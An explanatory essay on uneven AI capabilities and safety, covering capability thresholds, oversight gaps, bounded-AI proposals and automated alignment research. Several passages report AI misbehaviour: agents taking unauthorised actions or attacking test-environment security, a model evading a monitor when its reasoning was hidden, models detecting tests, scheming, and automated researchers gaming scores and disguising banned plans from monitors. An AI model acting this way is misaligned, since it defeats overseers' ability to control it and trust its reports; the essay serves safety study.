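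AI companies therefore judge dangerous capabilities one at a time and attach safeguards to each threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level for a capability needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first model it had put there. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

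- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. It also had experts assess Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where the model found and exploited unknown flaws. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

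OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence about Astra. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave that evidence as one reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. Axios]' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistake ordinary users' legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even when the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

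Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is the company's CB-1 threshold, and it requires safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests in real time. But Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Expert testers found that it struggled to produce genuinely new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice.

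The CB-2 decision also supports the main objection to worrying about single spikes. Morris and colleagues point out that a complex catastrophic act rarely depends on one narrow skill, because it requires reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. A model that reads biology superbly but has poor ideas lacks part of what the act requires. The objection is weaker for cybersecurity, where the target is software and the tools are code, so a single spike can provide most of what an attack requires. OpenAI's threshold reflects this, since both its conditions describe a model that needs almost no help.

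Separate thresholds cover only the dangers that someone thought to list, and they can be slow to check when automated tests aren't enough. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the same CB-2 decision for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the decision depended on tests that take a lot of human labour. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the threshold dated from May 2026. If companies release models every few weeks, expert testers could become a bottleneck.

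### Skill without a sense of context

Morris and colleagues use the name "Golem problem" for a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field but too little common sense to use that skill safely. In Jewish folklore, a golem is a clay figure that comes to life and obeys its maker, often too literally. Similarly, the system may pursue a narrowly defined goal and fail to foresee the consequences.

An agent that writes excellent code might still delete a colleague's only copy of a dataset to free up storage for an experiment. The agent's skill makes such a lapse more dangerous, because people tend to give a capable agent more access and check it less often.

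Morris and colleagues also give the opposite argument. A specialist may be unable to carry out a long plan that spans several fields, so it has to rely on people to fill the gaps, and they may notice a problem and stop. By this argument, a very uneven system is less likely to escape human control than an evenly able one. Morris and colleagues call this arguable and recommend empirical research on both possibilities.

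The two arguments are compatible because they concern different missing abilities. A gap protects people if the system would need the missing ability to cause harm, such as planning over several months, but endangers them if the system would need it to avoid causing harm, such as knowing which files matter to someone. A jaggedness score can't distinguish these cases. The protection disappears if the person who is supposed to fill a gap approves everything, or if another AI system fills it.

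After research and test agents at more than one AI company took unauthorised actions in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models behave in unintended ways from "very low" to "low". It is unclear how far such incidents support the Golem argument, because an agent that crosses a boundary may not have understood that the boundary was there, or may have understood and carried on. More common sense would help only in the first case.

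Some company tests suggest that models can become more capable and also better at staying within limits. OpenAI gave models extremely hard cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, with production safeguards off, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. In an Anthropic test designed to tempt the model, Opus 5.5 tried to cross a containment boundary in 1.5% of cases, and Anthropic rated all of these attempts as low severity.

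These results are encouraging but limited. OpenAI based its test on an earlier incident, so that test provides weaker evidence about temptations that nobody has thought of yet. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which can make them look safer than they are. And both tests concern boundaries that people had deliberately set. The agent that deleted the dataset might have broken no rule, so the Golem problem is harder to test for.

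### Results that arrive faster than people can check them

If an AI system produces research much faster than before, but judging that research takes as long as ever, more of it will go unchecked. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe this as an oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight here means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, such as by reviewing code for errors. Chan and colleagues also distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, because it may have enough reviewers and tools but, to save time or money, decide not to use them.

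An invented example shows how quickly the gap can grow. A research group produces 100 pieces of work a week, and 4% of them contain a serious defect. Reviewers read all 100 and catch three-quarters of the defects. Then AI triples the output, but the reviewers can still read only 100 pieces a week.

| Weekly output | Defects | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pieces, all reviewed | 4 | 3 | 1 |
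| 300 pieces, 100 reviewed | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 300 pieces, 100 reviewed, half the error rate | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Tripling the output multiplies the number of missed defects by nine. Even if AI halves the error rate, the group misses more than four times as many as before. To get back to one missed defect a week, the group would need to cut the error rate from 4% to about 0.4%.

The example resembles what He and colleagues found at a software company, where people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output grew. Uneven abilities can also make people less careful. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a system excel at one thing may overestimate how well it does everything else. Researchers who stop doing hands-on work may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

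Chan and colleagues describe the opposite possibility in equal detail. AI could take over routine work and leave researchers more time for review. AI systems also produce detailed logs, and companies can monitor an agent continuously, which employees would not accept. AI reviewers could also help. In the last row of the table, one that caught half the defects in the 200 unread pieces would reduce the number missed from 4.5 to 2.5. It would catch fewer if it had the same blind spots as the system that did the work.

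To find out which effect is larger, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Seven of them bear most directly on the gap:

| Metric | What a company would record | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight retrospectives | defects in AI-generated work, how people reviewed it, and when they found each defect | the gap itself |
| Researchers' time | the share of their time spent on reviewing AI output and other activities | oversight achieved |
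| High-stakes decisions | how AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run, and what oversight it had | oversight needed and achieved |
| Subversion incidents | the number and severity of attempts by AI to undermine research | oversight needed |
| Permission lists | which actions AI may take, and with what human approval | oversight needed |
| Red-teaming of oversight | how often monitoring catches an AI that has instructions to sabotage research | oversight capacity |
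| Headcount | the number, seniority and performance of human researchers | oversight capacity and oversight achieved |

Most of the other metrics, such as benchmark scores and the share of spending that goes on computing power, measure how much research AI does or how fast it progresses. They could all rise whether oversight stayed adequate or collapsed. Chan and colleagues also want companies to record, for subversion incidents, whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. That would help separate Golem-like accidents from other failures.

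The retrospectives are the most informative metric for this purpose, but Chan and colleagues expect them to take the most effort. A company can record a defect only after someone finds it. In the example, a group that never went back to check its unread work would record three defects a week both before and after its output tripled, even though the number of missed defects rose from one to nine.

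A company could avoid this by reviewing a random sample of finished work much more thoroughly than usual. The sample would have to be fairly large, because if 4% of the work is defective, a sample of 50 pieces has a 13% chance of containing no defects (0.96⁵⁰). For scientific papers, even a thorough review may not settle whether the work is defective, because experts disagree about what counts as a defect and some errors take years to emerge.

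Chan and colleagues propose these metrics but don't report measurements. Anthropic has published results from a test similar to the red-teaming one, in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without alerting an automated monitor. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning almost always caught Opus 5.5, but when the reasoning was hidden, the model succeeded 49% of the time on one test. Anthropic's ability to oversee its models therefore depends heavily on reading their reasoning, which a count of reviewers would not measure.

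AI with uneven abilities could also speed up safety research less than research that makes models more capable, because a model may hide its misbehaviour, which makes safety hard to score. Chan and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing AI's performance on the two kinds of research task, and by asking safety teams and other teams how much AI speeds them up. A company could start such a survey straight away, although people's reports of their own productivity are unreliable.

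### When people supply the missing abilities

A gap in a system's abilities offers little protection if its user can fill it. For example, a person can follow a language model's instructions to do physical work that the model can't do itself. Tests of the model alone could therefore underestimate what someone could do with it.

They could also overestimate it, and the best experimental evidence suggests they do, at least for beginners in 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.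 Nobody taught them the methods, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

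The language models may still have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the language-model group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At 1.4 times, a novice's 10% chance of completing a task would rise to 14%.

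The DNA task shows why the models didn't help more. They often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. People who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A trained biologist might have spotted the mistakes, while a beginner had to trust the answer or start again. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

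The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. So few participants did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

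The trial can't show what later models would do. Most of the models in it were from the generation of Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and participants got GPT-5 only after it came out in August. Hong and colleagues say that the results are not a worst-case estimate and don't cover models with extra tools, such as software that automates laboratory work. Users are also likely to get better at prompting. But the trial was also easier than reality in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could attempt some of the tasks separately.

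The trial also does not show how much a model helps an expert. Its results fit Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 makes errors that users without the relevant expertise miss. If the same is true of other models, a model's gaps limit beginners much more than specialists, who can correct the errors and supply the missing judgement. A repeat of the trial with current models should therefore include trained biologists as well as novices.

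### Whether a rising floor warns of new spikes

Morris and colleagues think developers should watch a model's floor, the level it reaches across nearly all abilities, as well as its spikes. They argue that a higher floor makes new dangerous spikes more likely, because specialised skills develop more easily on a broad base. It could also provide the planning and background knowledge needed to use a spike. They don't test the claim, and they add that a spike could still surprise anyone who tracked only the floor.

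AlphaFold shows that a system can excel at one task without broad ability. Broad ability is more plausibly necessary for tasks that draw on several skills at once, as results from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 suggest. In one part of a test, the model beat the far more capable Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

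A proper test would need scores for many successive models on one fixed list of abilities, including the dangerous ones, with human baselines. It would be too easy to show that floors and spikes rise together, because newer models are better at nearly everything. The floor has to improve the prediction of the next model's spikes beyond what the average and the existing spikes already predict:

next spike = a + b × floor + c × average + d × current spike

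If b is clearly above zero, the floor provides warning that the average and the individual capabilities do not. If b is close to zero, developers could monitor only those other measures without losing any warning. Each company releases only a few major models a year, so estimating b would require data from several companies that used the same tests. The floor is also hard to measure because one badly designed test can lower it.

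An experiment could show more clearly whether a broad base makes new spikes easier to create. A developer could take small models with similar average scores but different floors, give them the same extra training in a harmless skill that none of them had, and compare how much they improved. If the models with higher floors consistently gained more, that would support the idea.

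## Using or limiting narrowness for the sake of safety

If a dangerous act requires several abilities, a system that lacks one of them is safer, at least until someone supplies the missing ability. Some researchers want developers to leave such gaps on purpose. Others want to make AI unusually good at safety research, so that it can help before AI systems gain more dangerous abilities.

### Systems with a missing ingredient

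*Bounded AI might be viable* describes the first approach in terms very close to a capability profile. Developers would limit each dimension of capability separately. The system would be strong enough to do the work people want, but too weak in the abilities it would need to pursue a goal without limit and without anyone being able to interrupt it. Developers would then not have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims people intend, for a system that powerful.

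In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that people can control an AI system as a tool if it has only one or two of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable in its field but has little autonomy or generality, and a self-driving car is autonomous but not general. Aguirre argues that a system with all three could replace people and escape their control. He wants the strictest rules for that combination, including limits on computing power.

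By this test, many research systems are closer to the dangerous combination than the word "tool" suggests. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran on a general model and worked for six days with hardly any human help. They lacked research judgement, but this was not a deliberate safety measure.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose leaving out autonomy. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give the probability of each answer. If someone asked why the LEF1 studies disagree, the system would give several explanations and the probability of each, but it wouldn't set out to obtain tissue samples.

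A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high. The paper is a research plan, though, and the guardrail would depend on predicting rare events accurately, which is hard to test.

### Pressure to turn tools into agents

The best-known reply to such proposals is Gwern Branwen's earlier essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). It argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents are more useful because they can act on their conclusions without waiting for a person. They also become more intelligent, because a system learns more when it chooses its own data, experiments and computations than when people choose them.

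Research systems provide some evidence for both. PaperQA2, for example, was more accurate when it could choose its own steps. If an AI takes one minute to do a step and a person takes ten to approve it, removing the approval makes the work 11 times faster. A company that keeps the approval step will be at a disadvantage if its competitors drop it.

Defenders of narrow systems can accept most of this. Aguirre wants rules that apply to every developer, so that a company doesn't lose out by limiting its systems. Bengio's guardrail could be useful even if agents are widespread. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services also allows agents, as long as each has a bounded task.

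Gwern's argument seems right about what companies will do if nobody stops them, but it doesn't show that rules can't stop them. Enforcement would be difficult, because a scaffold is ordinary software. Someone could write one that repeatedly queries a Scientist AI for the action that would best achieve a goal, then carries out each answer. The model would still have no goals of its own, but the system would behave like an agent. Limits on computing power can restrict who trains a powerful model, but they do much less to control what people connect it to afterwards.

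### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can also try to remove one body of knowledge and keep the rest. The most direct way is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on both filtered and unfiltered data.

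Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. This durability matters most for models that anyone can download, since users can remove a safeguard that only trains a model to refuse.

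But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so a literature system could supply what the filter had removed. Filtering protects best when the model has no search tool, or when the tool's collection leaves out the same material.

The models were also small, and the filter removed facts about a fairly distinct subject. Filtering out an ability such as planning would be much harder, because texts about every subject contain planning. Removing all of those texts would make the model much less useful.

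### Which alignment research is easiest to automate

The opposite approach is to use AI's strengths for alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this is urgent because AI may soon speed up its own development. If safety work still depends on a small number of slow human researchers, they may not have enough time.

Carlsmith divides research by how people can tell whether it is good:

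| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | see whether a measurement improved | make a model cheat less often |
| Normal science | compare it with experiments, or check the mathematics | test whether a weak supervisor can bring out a stronger model's abilities |
| Conceptual research | think and argue about it | decide which threats matter and what the overall strategy should be |

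The categories depend on how people evaluate the work, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. People have no such test for conceptual research when they have to decide whether to rely on it. He thinks humans have a weak record of judging such work, since philosophers and futurists still disagree about many basic questions.

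He therefore wants to start by automating the first two kinds, then use them to improve how people judge the third. For example, researchers could train a model on data that excludes recent results in string theory. Physicists from other fields, who couldn't judge string theory on their own, would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. If they succeeded, the same method might help people evaluate other work that is too difficult for them.

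Researchers can also study how a model generalises. If they can check answers to easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones, they can train the model on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones. Good results are evidence that it would also do well on the hard problems, though the evidence is weaker if those problems differ in kind. A model that generalises from easy physics to hard physics might still give poor advice on strategy.

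### Carlsmith's sweet spot

A system can be useful for safety research without being safe itself. Carlsmith uses "AI for AI safety sweet spot" to mean a situation in which AI systems do a lot of valuable safety work but can't cause a catastrophe.

Carlsmith thinks this could be possible even with a scheming system, one that secretly seeks power while appearing to cooperate. People would have to check that the work is good and free of sabotage, get the system to do its best instead of holding back, and block other ways for it to cause harm, such as manipulating staff or copying itself to outside computers. He finds this frightening and would accept it only until the research made it possible to rule out scheming.

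Whether a system is in the sweet spot depends on the people using it as well as its capability profile. A company with good tests could safely use a model that would be dangerous at a careless company. The sweet spot should also be wider for experiments than for conceptual work, because sabotage is easier to hide in an argument that nobody can test.

### Bringing safety abilities forward

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discuss a company that has run out of time and has to hand almost all its safety work and strategic decisions to AI. They think this is very risky and would much rather have more time. But if a company has to do it, they think it should use AI systems only slightly more capable than the task requires.

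The task would require an unusual combination of skill in AI research and the ability to anticipate safety problems, do messy conceptual work and make good decisions when feedback is poor or absent. The systems would also need what Greenblatt and Stastny call wisdom, which includes weighing evidence well and noticing their own biases. Greenblatt and Stastny think a reasonable target is to match top human experts on safety.

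Companies have less reason to develop these abilities than to develop coding, because customers notice bad code quickly but may never discover bad strategic advice. Left to the market, AI systems could become extremely good at AI research and a few profitable kinds of work, and become useful for the hardest safety work only much later. Redwood Research wants to bring those safety abilities forward relative to more dangerous ones, and gives three reasons:

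- AI systems might be able to take over before they had every ability needed to automate safety research, although Greenblatt and Stastny consider this unlikely.
- A company that has to wait for one missing ability will meanwhile build systems that are more capable in general. Those are more likely to have hidden aims, especially if they can do a lot of reasoning that people can't read.
- If automated safety research starts earlier, it has more time to deal with other threats.

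An invented timetable shows how the result depends on spillover, meaning how far the same work also speeds up the dangerous abilities:

| Scenario | Safety abilities arrive | Dangerous abilities arrive | Head start for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort | month 30 | month 24 | −6 months |
| Special effort, little spillover | month 21 | month 22 | 1 month |
| Special effort, much spillover | month 21 | month 16 | −5 months |

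Safety research gets a small head start if there is little spillover, but is still five months late if there is a lot. In the second case, everyone preparing for the dangerous abilities also has eight fewer months to do so.

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest improving the profile by training on problems that need good judgement but are easy to score, such as forecasting or games with incomplete information. Developers could also pay experts for examples and feedback, and run experiments to find which training transfers to the abilities they want. The systems wouldn't have to excel at everything, because they could use some strengths to compensate for weaknesses. For instance, a research agenda based on formal proofs might benefit from a system that was extremely superhuman at mathematics, until some other stage became the bottleneck.

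### What the company would have to trust

For a handover, the systems would need not only the right abilities but also to apply themselves fully to tasks where nobody could tell if they hadn't. They would have to keep doing so through the equivalent of years or decades of human work. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly set scheming aside as a separate problem, but consider solving it essential.

One proposal is to test the systems in fields where people can judge the results. Evaluators could remove an established field from the training data and see whether the system makes sensible progress in it. Some organisations also have unpublished conceptual research, which a system could try to reproduce or improve without having seen it. Evaluators could also vary how much human checking a model receives in training and measure how its behaviour changes on harder tasks. If behaviour gets much worse with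 less checking, it will probably be bad on tasks that people can't check at all.

Such tests would be slow because someone has to read the results. Human experts may need many months to properly check work that takes years. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has only a few months, and they don't offer a reliable way to decide when a system has passed.

### Would better judgement mostly speed up AI development?

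Critics of this strategy argue that AI research and safety research need many of the same abilities. An agent without the poor judgement seen in the Kirgis study would be better at both alignment research and making more powerful models. Faster AI development would leave less time for work that AI can't easily speed up, such as negotiating a pause or building public support for new laws.

It may also be impossible to improve only one kind of reasoning. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics problems. The simple instruction to "think step by step" improved answers to many kinds of problem and helped to inspire models that reason at length before they answer. A method that makes a model better at philosophy might likewise improve reasoning in other fields.

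Supporters reply that the transfer is only partial. Scheming without getting caught, for instance, also depends on abilities such as hidden reasoning, which training in philosophy may not improve much. Carlsmith adds that AI companies already spend so much on capabilities that a small safety project would make little difference. Safety researchers could also avoid most of the problem by preparing to use new abilities as soon as they arrive, without trying to speed up their arrival.

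A weakness of the argument from small size is that if a small project can greatly improve an ability that companies have neglected, it may also give those companies something valuable. The argument works best for abilities that matter a lot for safety but little for profit or AI research. It is uncertain how many such abilities exist, and few arguments on either side are based on measurements.

A developer could measure the overlap between safety research and ordinary AI research by training several copies of a model on different kinds of conceptual problem, then testing each copy on both kinds of research. The strategy would help little if every kind of training improved both equally, but the developer could use any training that mainly improved safety research. The experiments Greenblatt and Stastny propose for finding useful transfer could also detect unwanted transfer if the tests included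 both kinds of research.

### Is trust the real bottleneck?

Another objection is that more capable models may become good at conceptual reasoning anyway, while nobody yet knows how to make them trustworthy. If so, safety researchers should work directly on making models trustworthy, which has fewer side effects.

Redwood Research's estimate partly supports this. Greenblatt and Stastny think that if companies carry on as usual, systems that aren't wise, competent or well aligned enough account for slightly more of the risk than systems that scheme. But for a careful company with several months to spare, they think scheming accounts for most of the remaining risk. Improving judgement would therefore most help careless companies, which are probably the least likely to make the effort.

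The objection overstates the case if it treats the two problems as entirely separate, because an honest system with poor judgement could approve a dangerous successor by mistake. But a company would still have to establish first that the system is honest, since better judgement would make a scheming system more effective at scheming.

### Could a system solve alignment but not rebel?

The most basic doubt is whether a system can be capable enough to help solve alignment but not capable enough to rebel. A system that can solve alignment must understand AI systems' motives very well, so it will probably understand its own. If its aims differ from its developers' aims, it may notice this and have the skill to act on it. Even if there is a narrow range of capability that is both useful and safe, companies competing to build more capable models may not stop there.

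The usual reply is that the system need not have harmful aims. Making a superintelligence safe may be extremely difficult, but it could be much easier to build a safe system that matches human experts, and that system could help make the next one safe. Carlsmith points out that building such a system can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly. He also doubts that every system doing alignment research needs long-term goals. A system that spends an afternoon testing a method could have only a short-term task, even if the field as a whole has a long-term aim.

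This reply is more convincing for separate experiments than for a complete handover, because someone who manages a research programme for years has to care about what happens beyond the current task. Greenblatt and Stastny also worry that such a role might require an ability to learn that could quickly make a system superhuman at almost everything. They think it probably doesn't, but they have no particular solution if it does. They therefore share some of the critics' worry that the sweet spot may be narrow, though they are more hopeful about making the systems in it trustworthy.

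### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which tested AI agents on the most measurable part of alignment research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to reduce ten known language-model faults in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

For each fault, four other agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this loop:

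1. An agent reads the survey and earlier results, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it sees any result.
3. Two automated monitors check that the code follows the rules and matches the paper.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program tests the trained model and posts the scores for all five agents to see.

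The rules banned training on test questions. They also banned training on answers from stronger models, so an agent couldn't succeed by having the small model copy Claude.

Each fault had three to five tests, and the score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

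The best method made substantial progress on every fault:

| Fault | Behaviour | Gap closed | Size of larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits the scoring instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | says what it privately knows to be false, under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% | 2 times |
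| Jailbreaks | answers a harmful request because of a trick in its wording | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions for unnecessary advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
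| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's false belief | 26% | 2 times |

These gains extended beyond the tests that the agents had optimised for. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. For sycophancy, this test was a new dataset in which the user keeps pushing back. The selected methods also worked on larger models, some from a different developer. The trained models did better in almost every comparison when another AI tried to provoke the fault in open-ended conversations. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

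Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study therefore rules out a collapse in these abilities, but not a noticeable loss.

### Twenty-eight experienced researchers

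For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They could use AI to search the literature and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults.

The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

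Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, mainly because the people could not improve their ideas after seeing the results. Each person submitted an idea, which the study's team implemented, while the agents saw every score and could try again. With the results, a researcher whose idea failed because of one poor setting might have fixed it in an afternoon.

The agents' best score for each fault is the highest of roughly 150, and each score contains some random error. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of that error above the true value. With four methods, close to the average number of human ideas per fault, it would be about one standard deviation above. The team also trained each human idea three times, which should have reduced the error in the human scores. Results on the new tests and larger models show that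 the agents' gains were real, but luck may still account for part of their lead over people.

The study shows that a cheap automated search can beat a single attempt by an experienced researcher. It doesn't show that the agents have better ideas on average, or that they would beat a person who had the same chips and 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

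A second experiment gave each of 30 fresh runs one of the human ideas as a starting point. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents didn't need that kind of guidance. But both groups had read the same human literature, which the agents relied on heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one approach from an earlier paper.

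### What scored problems leave untested

People did much of the difficult thinking before the agents started. They chose the ten faults, collected tests for each, and read about 25 questions and 25 answers from every test to make sure it measured the right thing. The agents' work falls mostly in Carlsmith's "number go up" category, which he expected to be easiest to automate. An agent in this set-up can't discover a fault that nobody has named, because it would have no score to improve.

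The method also needs quick results. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for three days, testing 150 methods takes 90 days, even with five tests running in parallel. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research could therefore fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which could bring the faults back.

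An automated researcher could also learn to cheat better. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a test or disguised a banned plan so that the monitor wouldn't recognize it. None of these became a winning method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A scheming researcher would try harder, and it might improve the score while leaving a fault that no test measured.

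In an early study, Chen and colleagues applied the approach to a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the score covered only the same ten faults, and Sonnet 5 had used that kind of test to guide its work. The released model's training also had to address many other problems.

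A harder test would give the agents a model with an unknown fault and ask them to find the fault, design a way to measure it, and repair it. Chen and colleagues mainly tested the repair step. METR's test-design task comes closer to testing the design step, and the models produced nothing on it that METR's researchers considered useful.
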